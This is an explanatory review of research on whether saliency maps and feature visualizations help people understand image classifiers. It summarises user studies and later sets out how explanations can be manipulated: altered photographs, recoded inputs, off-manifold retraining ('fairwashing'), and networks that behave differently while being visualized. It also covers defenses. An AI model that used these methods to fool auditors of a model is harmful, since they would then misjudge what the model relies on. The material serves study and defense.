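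Colin and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the regions that the maps highlighted in the two classes, using a computer measure of visual similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped. For foxes, the regions looked very similar with every method. This supports the explanation but does not settle it, because the data come from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. The network's mistakes about foxes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

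The same idea makes sense of Chu and colleagues' results. People guessing an age already know to look at the face, but they are unsure how many years a wrinkle adds. Even a perfect map cannot show this, so it matters little if the map is random. Müller found that the quality of the maps generally had surprisingly little effect on performance. In one study, well-placed maps led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

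Research on visual inspection suggests that saliency maps could help more in tasks where people don't know where to look. In these tasks, highlighting the right part of an image has consistently helped people find targets. Müller had to leave out studies that used saliency maps for such tasks because they did not separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the model's answer.

The review also covers interviews with professional developers, who found maps useful for forming and testing hypotheses about what a model relies on. But some stopped looking for problems once they found one that seemed plausible in a few examples. Atrey and colleagues advise testing each hypothesis, which would guard against treating a few suggestive maps as proof.

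### User studies from 2026

Some studies published since Müller's February 2024 literature search still rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience saw gradient maps from networks trained in three ways. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. The students did not have to predict anything or find errors, so their ratings cannot show whether one way of training makes the maps more useful.

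*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) compares maps with human judgment. Participants marked the parts of seven artworks they considered relevant to a label, such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary", and then ranked maps from seven methods. Like Cedro and Chlebus's comparison with hand-drawn masks, the study measures how well a map matches people's expectations, not whether it is faithful or useful.

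In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heat maps of photographs containing at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on, without knowing the text prompt used to make the map. This task has a right answer and tests whether people can read a map, much like Kim and colleagues' question about which species the network had chosen. But participants answered with the map in front of them, so they did not have to predict the model's behavior on a new image or judge whether it was right. None of these three studies therefore changes the conclusion from the earlier experiments.

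## Whether feature visualizations help people predict what a unit responds to

The user studies of saliency maps tested whether people could predict or correct a network's final answer. A feature visualization describes a single unit inside the network, so the corresponding test asks people to study the picture and predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. Researchers refined these pictures for about a decade before Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Most later experiments use a version of their task.

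### One trial from start to finish

Borowski and colleagues tested units of GoogLeNet, treating each channel as one unit and averaging its activation over all positions in the image. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the activation each produced and kept those at the top and bottom.

Each trial shows nine reference images on the left of the screen that activate the unit as little as possible, and nine on the right that activate it as strongly as possible. In the center are two new photographs, the query images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. For example, if the images on the right show dogs and those on the left show people, a photograph of a terrier is a better choice than one of a crowd. The participant answers by clicking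 a number from 1 to 3 next to the chosen photograph to show how confident they are, and then sees which answer was right.

The conditions differ in the reference images. In the natural condition, participants see photographs from the two ends of the ranking, with the natural exemplars on the right. In the synthetic condition, they see feature visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method. Reversing the method minimizes the unit's activation and produces the images on the left. An extra term in the optimization makes the nine images differ from one another, in case the unit responds to several things. In a control condition, participants see no reference images.

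Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by using two query images that produce very different activations and giving participants feedback after every trial. The scores therefore estimate the most the pictures can help, and people would probably do worse on ordinary photographs.

### Photographs beat synthetic images

In the first experiment, ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 units. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. Feature visualizations raised their accuracy to 82%, so the visualizations carry information about the units. But accuracy was 92% with natural exemplars, photographs that Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with the photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

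The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and varied how many reference images they saw. Most of the same researchers later repeated the comparison online with 260 crowdworkers.

| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 experts | Nine low, nine high | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine low, nine high | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One high | 64% | 73% |
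| Online repeat, 260 people | Nine low, nine high | 65% | 84% |

Photographs won every time, but the benefit of the synthetic images is hard to pin down, because their score under nominally the same conditions ranged from 65% to 82%. The experiments used different selections of units, which may explain part of the spread. The row with a single image matters because many publications show just one feature visualization per unit. Someone who sees only that picture picks the right photograph less than two times in three. (The paper's abstract gives 65% for this condition and its results section 64%.)

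Experts and lay people did about equally well, and both did better with photographs than with feature visualizations. Because researchers might publish feature visualizations only of units that happen to look clear, the first experiment included nine hand-picked units among its 45, mostly from Olah and colleagues' own examples. People did slightly better on these than on random units. The difference was not significant for either kind of image alone, but an analysis that pooled the two found a small effect. Nine units are too few to be sure, but hand-picking does not seem to be the main reason feature visualizations look informative.

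Synthetic images and photographs also do not always fail on the same units. For one unit, only four of the ten experts were right with synthetic images, compared with nine with photographs. For another, it was the other way around. Borowski and colleagues thought the reference images in the hard cases were too diverse or had nothing in common that a person could name. They admitted they were often surprised when participants answered correctly.

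The comparison may favor photographs, because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural images, so a good explanation should help with those. This is a fair answer for anyone who wants to audit a classifier, but it doesn't settle whether the synthetic images misrepresent the unit or are just hard for people to relate to photographs.

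The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they may show how the units behave far outside their normal range. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization once it reached the activation of the best photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so there was no simple way to match the two conditions.

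### Predicting what happens when part of the image is covered

Advocates of feature visualization could still argue that the task did not test the method's main advantage, which is that it should separate the cause of an activation from things that merely appear alongside it. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will show birds, and a person who wrongly concludes that it responds to beaks will still pick the right query image.

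In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this advantage should matter. They reasoned that someone who understands the cause of an effect can predict what an intervention will do. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to feathers can predict that covering a bird's wing will reduce the unit's activation more than covering the beak, but knowing only that the unit responds to photographs of birds isn't enough to predict this.

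Each trial was built from a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit. A program covered part of the photograph with a plain square, 40% as wide as the image, tried every position, and kept the two copies with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw the original, the two covered copies and nine strongly activating reference images, and were asked which copy activated the unit more. The task included no weakly activating reference images.

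The experiment used 18 units and 323 crowdworkers. In each of five conditions, 50 workers passed the quality checks. The workers saw synthetic images, natural exemplars, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit's response, or no reference images. If any images could reveal the answer, the blurred photographs should have.

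People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with feature visualizations (67% is the figure in the results section; the abstract gives 68%). With each of the three alternatives, they were right between 66% and 67% of the time. The improvement from feature visualizations over no images was statistically significant, but the study did not find their supposed causal advantage over photographs.

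Two simple rules that use no information about the unit would each score 63%, which makes even the small benefit look less impressive. One is to always choose the copy whose square hides less of the main object, and the other is to choose the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. People's answers agreed most closely with those of a program that predicts where people look in a photograph, so many participants may have relied partly on what stood out.

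The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort is not a good explanation for the low scores. Their results also show that the task is hard. A square of fixed size may hide several features at once, or only part of a feature that is spread over the image, so even someone who understood the unit well might not know which copy to choose. People tended to do better when the unit's activations for the two copies differed more. They also did much better on some units than on others, and one of the easier units seemed to respond to yellow and black.

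*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which compares visualization methods, had a similar result. It used the occlusion task with 174 people and three networks, and found no significant difference between showing visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method and showing none.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

All the units in the 2020 and 2021 studies came from GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014. Newer networks might be easier to understand, for two reasons. A larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to represent several features. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's.

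Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with nine networks. The networks had from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network) and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. Using Borowski and colleagues' task, the researchers collected more than 130,000 answers from crowdworkers about 767 units. About 76,000 answers passed the quality checks, and 30 people judged each unit.

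With natural exemplars, people scored about 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. If anything, people scored lower on ConvNeXt-B and the standard vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. With feature visualizations, scores tended to be lower for networks that classified images more accurately.

Natural exemplars helped people more than feature visualizations did in all seven networks where both were tested. The researchers did not make feature visualizations for the two vision transformers because the available method adds large amounts of noise during optimization, which they considered close to a random search, and without the noise the images were unintelligible. For the other networks, they adjusted the optimization separately for each unit so that the settings would not favor GoogLeNet, for which the method had been tuned. The synthetic images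 activated each unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

The one notable exception to the poor results for synthetic images was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples. Such a network should respond less to the static-like patterns that spoil activation maximization. People did substantially better with its feature visualizations than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than with those of any other network except GoogLeNet. The quality of the visualizations therefore depends partly on how the network is trained. Even for this network, though, photographs were far more helpful.

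Feature visualizations also left people unable to tell when their answers were right. For almost every network, people who saw photographs were right more often when they felt sure, but with feature visualizations this was true for at most two networks.

In a further experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme query images. Their earlier query images were the photographs that activated a unit most and least in the whole training set. The new ones came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, while the reference images stayed as extreme as before. The researchers tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images and captions.

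This small change brought accuracy with feature visualizations down close to chance. Accuracy with natural exemplars also fell sharply, and it fell further when the researchers used the 95th and 85th percentiles. They did not test feature visualizations at those levels because accuracy was already so close to chance. How easy a unit was in the original task did little to predict how far its score would drop.

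The researchers considered whether the harder task was unfair. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly formed a separate cluster in its activations, the reference images might illustrate one kind of behavior and the query images another. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This only partly answers the concern, because the harder task used other networks and a smooth distribution can still combine responses to different things. But even if the content does change with the level of activation, a person who has seen only the extremes still cannot tell how the unit responds to nearly all the photographs the network will process.

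### Replacing the human judges

Payments to crowdworkers in the 2023 study came to about $12,000, and testing every unit of GoogLeNet alone would have cost about twice as much. The researchers therefore published their data so that others could develop an automated substitute for human judgments. An early attempt, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), replaced people with LPIPS, a program that estimates how similar two images look. Its results matched people's answers for the early layers of ResNet-50.

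Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer similarity program called DreamSim, whose developers had tuned it to agree with human judgments. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating query images, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of reference images. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a query image and a set. The probability of a right answer is then

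$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big]}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The Machine Interpretability Score of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The only adjustable number is $\tau$, which the researchers set to 0.16 using 5% of the human data. (They print it as a multiplier, but similarities of this kind lie between −1 and 1, so no score could then exceed 0.66. Since they report scores of 0.99, they presumably divided by it.)

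Suppose the strongly activating query image has an average similarity of 0.5 to the right-hand images and 0.3 to the left-hand ones, and the other query image has average similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, respectively. The numerator is $0.2 - (-0.1) = 0.3$, and $p$ is 0.87.

The score predicts human performance well. Its correlation with human performance was 0.98 across the networks in the 2023 study and 0.80 across individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the human data. With LPIPS, the correlation across units was only about 0.5. The researchers also tested the score on units that people had not judged before. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the experiment with 236 crowdworkers. People found the high-scoring units much easier than randomly chosen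 ones and the low-scoring units much harder.

Without having to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using natural exemplars as reference images. The average score per network ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Networks differed mostly in how many nearly unintelligible units they had, while their best units scored about the same.

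They also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colors and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Before training, the score was already above chance because many units with random weights respond to color. People can therefore find a unit predictable even when the network has learned nothing, so a high score doesn't show that the unit does anything useful.

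### Solving the task by elimination

A participant can also succeed in Borowski and colleagues' task without knowing what activates the unit. If the weakly activating images on the left all show corn and one of the query images shows corn, the other must be the answer. Some participants in the first experiment reported using this strategy and considered the weakly activating images a crucial clue.

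Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much it contributes in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated trials from the 2023 study for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking (around 25,000th out of 50,000), which give almost no information about what the unit responds to.

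People should have scored 50% if the task measured only whether they recognized what activates the unit. Instead, they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%), both significantly above chance. Elimination therefore helps, and it helps more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, ResNet-50 has a gain of 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 has a gain of 26 or 27, so ViT-B/32 now ranks higher.

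The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. ResNet-50 had less room to improve, since it started from 60.0%. As a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, the gains are

$$\frac{83 - 60.0}{100 - 60.0} \approx 0.57 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} \approx 0.57,$$

which is a tie. Neither correction is clearly right, because people who recognize the feature don't need elimination, and the two sources of success may overlap. The control experiment is better evidence that the task cannot rank these networks than that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable one.

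The computed score has the same problem, because elimination can raise it too. In the earlier example, suppose the right-hand images are uninformative, with a similarity of 0.4 to both query images. The left-hand images alone still give $(0.4 - 0.3) - (0.4 - 0.45) = 0.15$, and $p$ is 0.72. The baselines of the two networks that Colin and colleagues tested differ by more than six percentage points, while all 835 networks in the computed ranking fall within about eleven. Differences in how well elimination works could therefore account for much of the ranking, including some of its correlation with accuracy. Other computed measures also give different rankings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clear the common theme of a unit's top images is, and by its measures smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually less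 interpretable.

It is safer to claim only that scale has brought no large improvement. The 2023 researchers decided beforehand that only a difference of at least ten percentage points would matter in practice, and the two measured baselines differ by less than that.

Comparisons between kinds of picture within one network are more reliable, because the units and their shortcuts are largely the same in both conditions. However, the weakly activating images are also photographs in one condition and synthetic in the other, and people may find it easier to eliminate a query image by comparing it with photographs. This could have inflated the advantage of natural exemplars. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, the advantage was 19 percentage points with the full set of reference images and 9 with a single strongly activating image, although the full set also gave people more to learn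 from.

But elimination cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs. They also helped people more than feature visualizations did when people saw only strongly activating images, whether one or nine. The occlusion task did not include weakly activating images, so elimination does not affect its finding that feature visualizations offer no special causal insight. And if elimination raised scores in the harder version of the 2023 task, people learned even less from the feature visualizations than their near-chance results suggest.

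### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues proposed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They tested features instead of individual neurons, and found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. To compare similar features across networks, they used the same 559 photographs for every network and chose the three features that contributed most to its prediction for each photograph.

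For every feature, participants saw a synthetic visualization, nine natural exemplars and a heat map of each exemplar showing where the feature was active. In the first task, they looked at a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The researchers compared the click with a heat map of that photograph, which they made by hiding random parts of it and measuring the effect on the feature.

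Let $p$ be the share of pixels in the heat map that score lower than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that score lower than the map's average. The localizability score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel that has a higher value than 85% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one that has a higher value than 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance.

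However, a random click has an expected score of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.4 in this example, rather than 0.5. The expected score is lower for maps in which a few bright pixels raise the average. The baseline therefore still varies between networks, though the variation puts features with small, concentrated areas of activity at a disadvantage. People may also do well without learning anything from the explanation, because the features matter to the network's prediction and clicking on the main object will therefore often be right.

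In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A program that compares text with images measured how well each description fit the parts of the exemplars where the feature was most active. The researchers call this score plausibility, and it is about 0.19 for unrelated descriptions and images. They also measured agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

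The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Two of the six vision transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labeled images. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large collections of data. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions.

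| Network | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least on what they were. As in the saliency studies, people's sense that they understood an explanation was a poor guide to whether they did.

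The size of the gap depends on the heat maps used to score the clicks. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps made with a different method, ViT-B stayed first with 73.8%, but DINOv3 and CLIP were close behind with 72.4% and 72.2%, and ViT-S fell below both. DINOv2 and SigLIP were still last. So it is fairly clear that some foundation models have features that are harder to locate, but much less clear that all of them do.

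Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, because they found no significant correlations with any of three benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since they tested only six networks. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing an image into labeled regions was −0.77, which would be substantial if it held up in a larger sample. All three measures did correlate significantly with how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image. This makes sense, since a feature that is active in one small area gives people something specific to point to and name.

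These tasks were meant to compare networks rather than types of image. Participants saw the synthetic visualization, the photographs and the heat maps together, so their scores do not show whether the synthetic visualization helped them.

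## How both kinds of picture can be made to mislead

A developer with something to hide might alter a network or a photograph to change the explanation, which nobody had done in the user studies. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. The same definition works for saliency maps, with the network's predictions in place of the unit's behavior. The definition specifies relevant data because image classifiers are used on photographs, so their behavior on random static makes no difference to users.

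Geirhos and colleagues also give a formal version. Write $m(u)$ for the picture of unit $u$, and $u \sim v$ if two units behave alike on relevant data. The method is unreliable if there are units $u$ and $v$ with

$$m(u) = m(v) \quad \text{but not} \quad u \sim v.$$

This describes units that have the same picture but behave differently, while the verbal definition describes a unit that has a different picture but behaves the same. One manipulated unit can show both failures. For example, if a unit responds to photographs like a feather detector but has a donut detector's picture, the picture misrepresents its behavior whether the unit is compared with a feather detector or a donut detector.

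Anyone who supplies an image, such as a person submitting a scan with an insurance claim, can alter it. Usually only the developer can alter the network, but doing so can change the saliency maps of every image at once. A feature visualization has no input photograph, so misleading someone with it requires control of the network or of the program that makes the picture.

### Altering the photograph

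Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to a photograph that are too small to see and keep the predicted label the same, but alter the saliency map as much as possible. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly. The network's confidence barely changed, but the maps changed greatly. For one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to manipulate.

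Even when the researchers only added random noise, moving each pixel value up or down by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the maps stayed about the same, so a viewer would notice less change than this figure suggests.

An attacker can also choose what the map will show, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) demonstrated in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog so that its map became that of a cat photograph. Another altered photograph produced a map containing a statement that the explanation was manipulated. The manipulation worked for all six methods they tried, including Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. On VGG-16, with 100 photographs per method, the predicted class always stayed the same and the outputs typically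 changed by about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the function the network computes. The images that get the same score as a given photograph form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the score. In ReLU networks the surface has many sharp bends, because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero.

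The softplus function is a rounded version of the ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

It is close to a ReLU when $\beta$ is large and bends more gently when $\beta$ is small. If a neuron's input rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of a ReLU goes from 0 to 1, while the slope of a softplus with $\beta = 1$ only goes from 0.475 to 0.525. For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score have gradient maps $h$, scaled to length one, that satisfy

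$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Lowering $\beta$ therefore limits how much an attacker can change the map.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that their attacks work because the network is fragile, not because the gradient method is broken. The map correctly shows the network's slopes at both the original photograph and the altered one, but those slopes differ. This distinction is useful for deciding what to repair, but it doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. Two scans that look identical and get the same diagnosis could still produce maps that lead the doctor to different biopsy sites.

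### Smoothing and its limits

The bound suggests a simple defense. Dombrowski and colleagues let the original network make the prediction, but compute the map after replacing every ReLU with a softplus whose $\beta$ is around 1. This recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs for all the methods they considered. For a network with a single layer, they proved that the result equals SmoothGrad with unlimited samples and a particular kind of noise. The softplus method needs only one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

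An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map. Both defenses made such attacks much harder but not impossible. They also make the map less faithful, because the softplus map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction, and SmoothGrad describes a neighborhood of the photograph instead of the photograph.

Other researchers have changed how the network is trained. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that keeping the weights small, using softplus from the start and penalizing curvature each made maps harder to manipulate, and worked best together. Training a network to withstand adversarial examples is less dependable. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, it usually makes maps steadier when the input changes, but can make them less stable when the change preserves the prediction, as an attacker's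 change would here. The study added a smoothing step inside the network to counteract this.

Some recent methods offer guarantees based on randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and calculates a radius within which no change to the image can alter that answer. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) extends the idea to smoothed saliency maps. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a guarantee for each pixel by treating the map as a division of the image into regions. These guarantees cover only changes to the image, so a certified map may be stable but still mislead if a developer has altered the network.

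The problem also affects newer models. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steered the explanation maps of CLIP-based models towards chosen targets while preserving the predictions.

### Recoding the input

The simplest way to change maps through the network requires no training. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) shifted the brightness values in MNIST images from a 0 to 1 scale to a −1 to 0 scale, and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift. Every later computation stays the same, and so do the predictions.

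Suppose a neuron multiplies a gray pixel of 0.5 by a weight of 2 and gets 1. After the recoding, the pixel is −0.5 and the neuron adds a constant of 2, which again gives 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1. For a black pixel, this product changes from 0 to −2, so the background of a digit, which used to score zero, now has a nonzero score.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients gave the same map when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, but not when it was an image of zeros. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was averaging. Guided Backpropagation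 passes this test but does badly on the test that randomizes the weights, so the two tests detect different faults.

Integrated Gradients was arguably correct mathematically in both cases, because it compared the digit with a different image each time. A baseline of zeros is a black image on the original scale and a white one on the new scale. But a person who sees only the finished map, and does not know how the developer coded the pixels, can't tell which image the digit was compared with.

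### Slopes in directions that real images never take

A developer who retrains the network has far more freedom. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A limited number of changes to a photograph, such as a shift in the lighting or a turn of the head, produce another realistic photograph, while most combinations of pixel changes produce static. Training determines the network's slopes only along the realistic directions, because the data contain no examples of the others. The gradient includes the slopes in all directions, and most of them have no effect on the network's predictions on real data.

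They illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants on gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient shows that the bank discriminates against women. Now the bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero, so the bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing a decision. If it adds 1,000 times the expression, the gradient changes from

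$$(0.9,\; 0.1,\; 0) \quad \text{to} \quad (0.9,\; 400.1,\; -1000).$$

Gender now looks negligible next to income and taxes. Completeness does not prevent this. For a man with an income of 1, the contributions measured from zero are 0.9, 400.1 and −400, which still add up to a score of 1.

Anders and colleagues proved a general version. Let $D$ be the number of pixel values in an image and $d$ the number of directions in which real images vary. For any classifier and any target map, some other classifier gives exactly the same output on all real data, and its gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most

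$$\frac{d}{D}$$

when the map values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If an image has 3,072 values and real images vary in 30 directions, the error is at most about 0.01. The theorem assumes that real images lie exactly on a smooth surface with few dimensions, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the other classifier.

On three datasets of small images, Anders and colleagues retrained networks so that the saliency map of every image showed the number 42. The maps closely resembled the target (SSIM around 0.8), and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single retrained network produced misleading maps with all three methods: gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

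### Altered maps across ImageNet

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had already shown in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that this works for full-sized photographs and standard networks. In one experiment, they retrained three networks so that Grad-CAM would highlight the edges of the image regardless of where the object was. They then checked the effect on 10,000 photographs they had not used in the retraining.

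| Network | Maps that moved to the edges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

Heo and colleagues also tried to alter networks so that, in images combining an elephant and a fire truck, the map for "elephant" would highlight the truck and vice versa. By their criterion, this succeeded in about 95% of the images with layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-19, but almost never on DenseNet-121. Altering a network to distort one method's maps often distorted other methods' maps too, to varying degrees.

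Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what the networks relied on, which would make the new maps accurate. They disturbed parts of the image in different orders and measured the effect on one of the altered DenseNet-121 networks. Using the order given by the original network's map affected the altered network about as much as it affected the original. Using the order given by the altered network's own map had less effect than a random order. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same evidence as before, while its new map highlighted other parts of the image.

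Grad-CAM passed the randomization test but was still vulnerable to this kind of retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could produce convincingly false SmoothGrad maps only by giving up around 10% of top-5 accuracy, a loss that an auditor would notice.

As a more direct defense, Anders and colleagues proposed removing the part of the map that lies in unrealistic directions. In the loan example, this turns both gradients into about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so gender again has the largest value. The defense was hard to defeat, even with networks trained specifically to do so. But it requires first working out which directions are realistic. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding and challenging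 for ImageNet.

Researchers are still working on defenses for Grad-CAM and related methods. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) argues that these methods are easy to mislead because they explain the score of one class in isolation. It proposes a map based on the network's full decision.

### Why feature visualizations are exposed

Activation maximization starts from noise and ends with a synthetic image, and none of the images it produces along the way look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish these images from photographs, and it was right on 99.49% of new examples. A network can therefore behave one way on photographs and another way while someone is visualizing its units. Accuracy tests use only photographs, so they would not reveal the second behavior.

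Geirhos and colleagues built such networks in two ways. One was to add components to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) that recognize which kind of image the network is processing. This let them replace the picture for each unit in the last layer with that of an unrelated unit, or with one they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. When they replaced the pictures for the whole layer, top-1 accuracy fell from 69.146% to 68.744% and top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%. The loss came from the rare cases in which the added components mistook one kind of image for the other.

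The second way exploits the much stronger activations that feature visualizations produce, so it does not need to recognize the image. Geirhos and colleagues modified a ResNet-50 by adding components that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs reach and take over at higher levels. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, while top-1 and top-5 accuracy did not change.

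An auditor who inspects the architecture could find these additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, 2024) therefore tried to change the pictures by adjusting only the existing weights. The results were less exact. In a ResNet-50, the picture for "wolf spider" took on features of the target photograph, including a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of its tennis ball, but did not reproduce the photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%.

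Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues replaced the picture of the "cat" unit with a goldfish in 16 versions of one architecture. The narrowest versions lost 30 to 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost 2 to 5. This is a bad sign for feature visualization, since the networks people most want to audit tend to be large.

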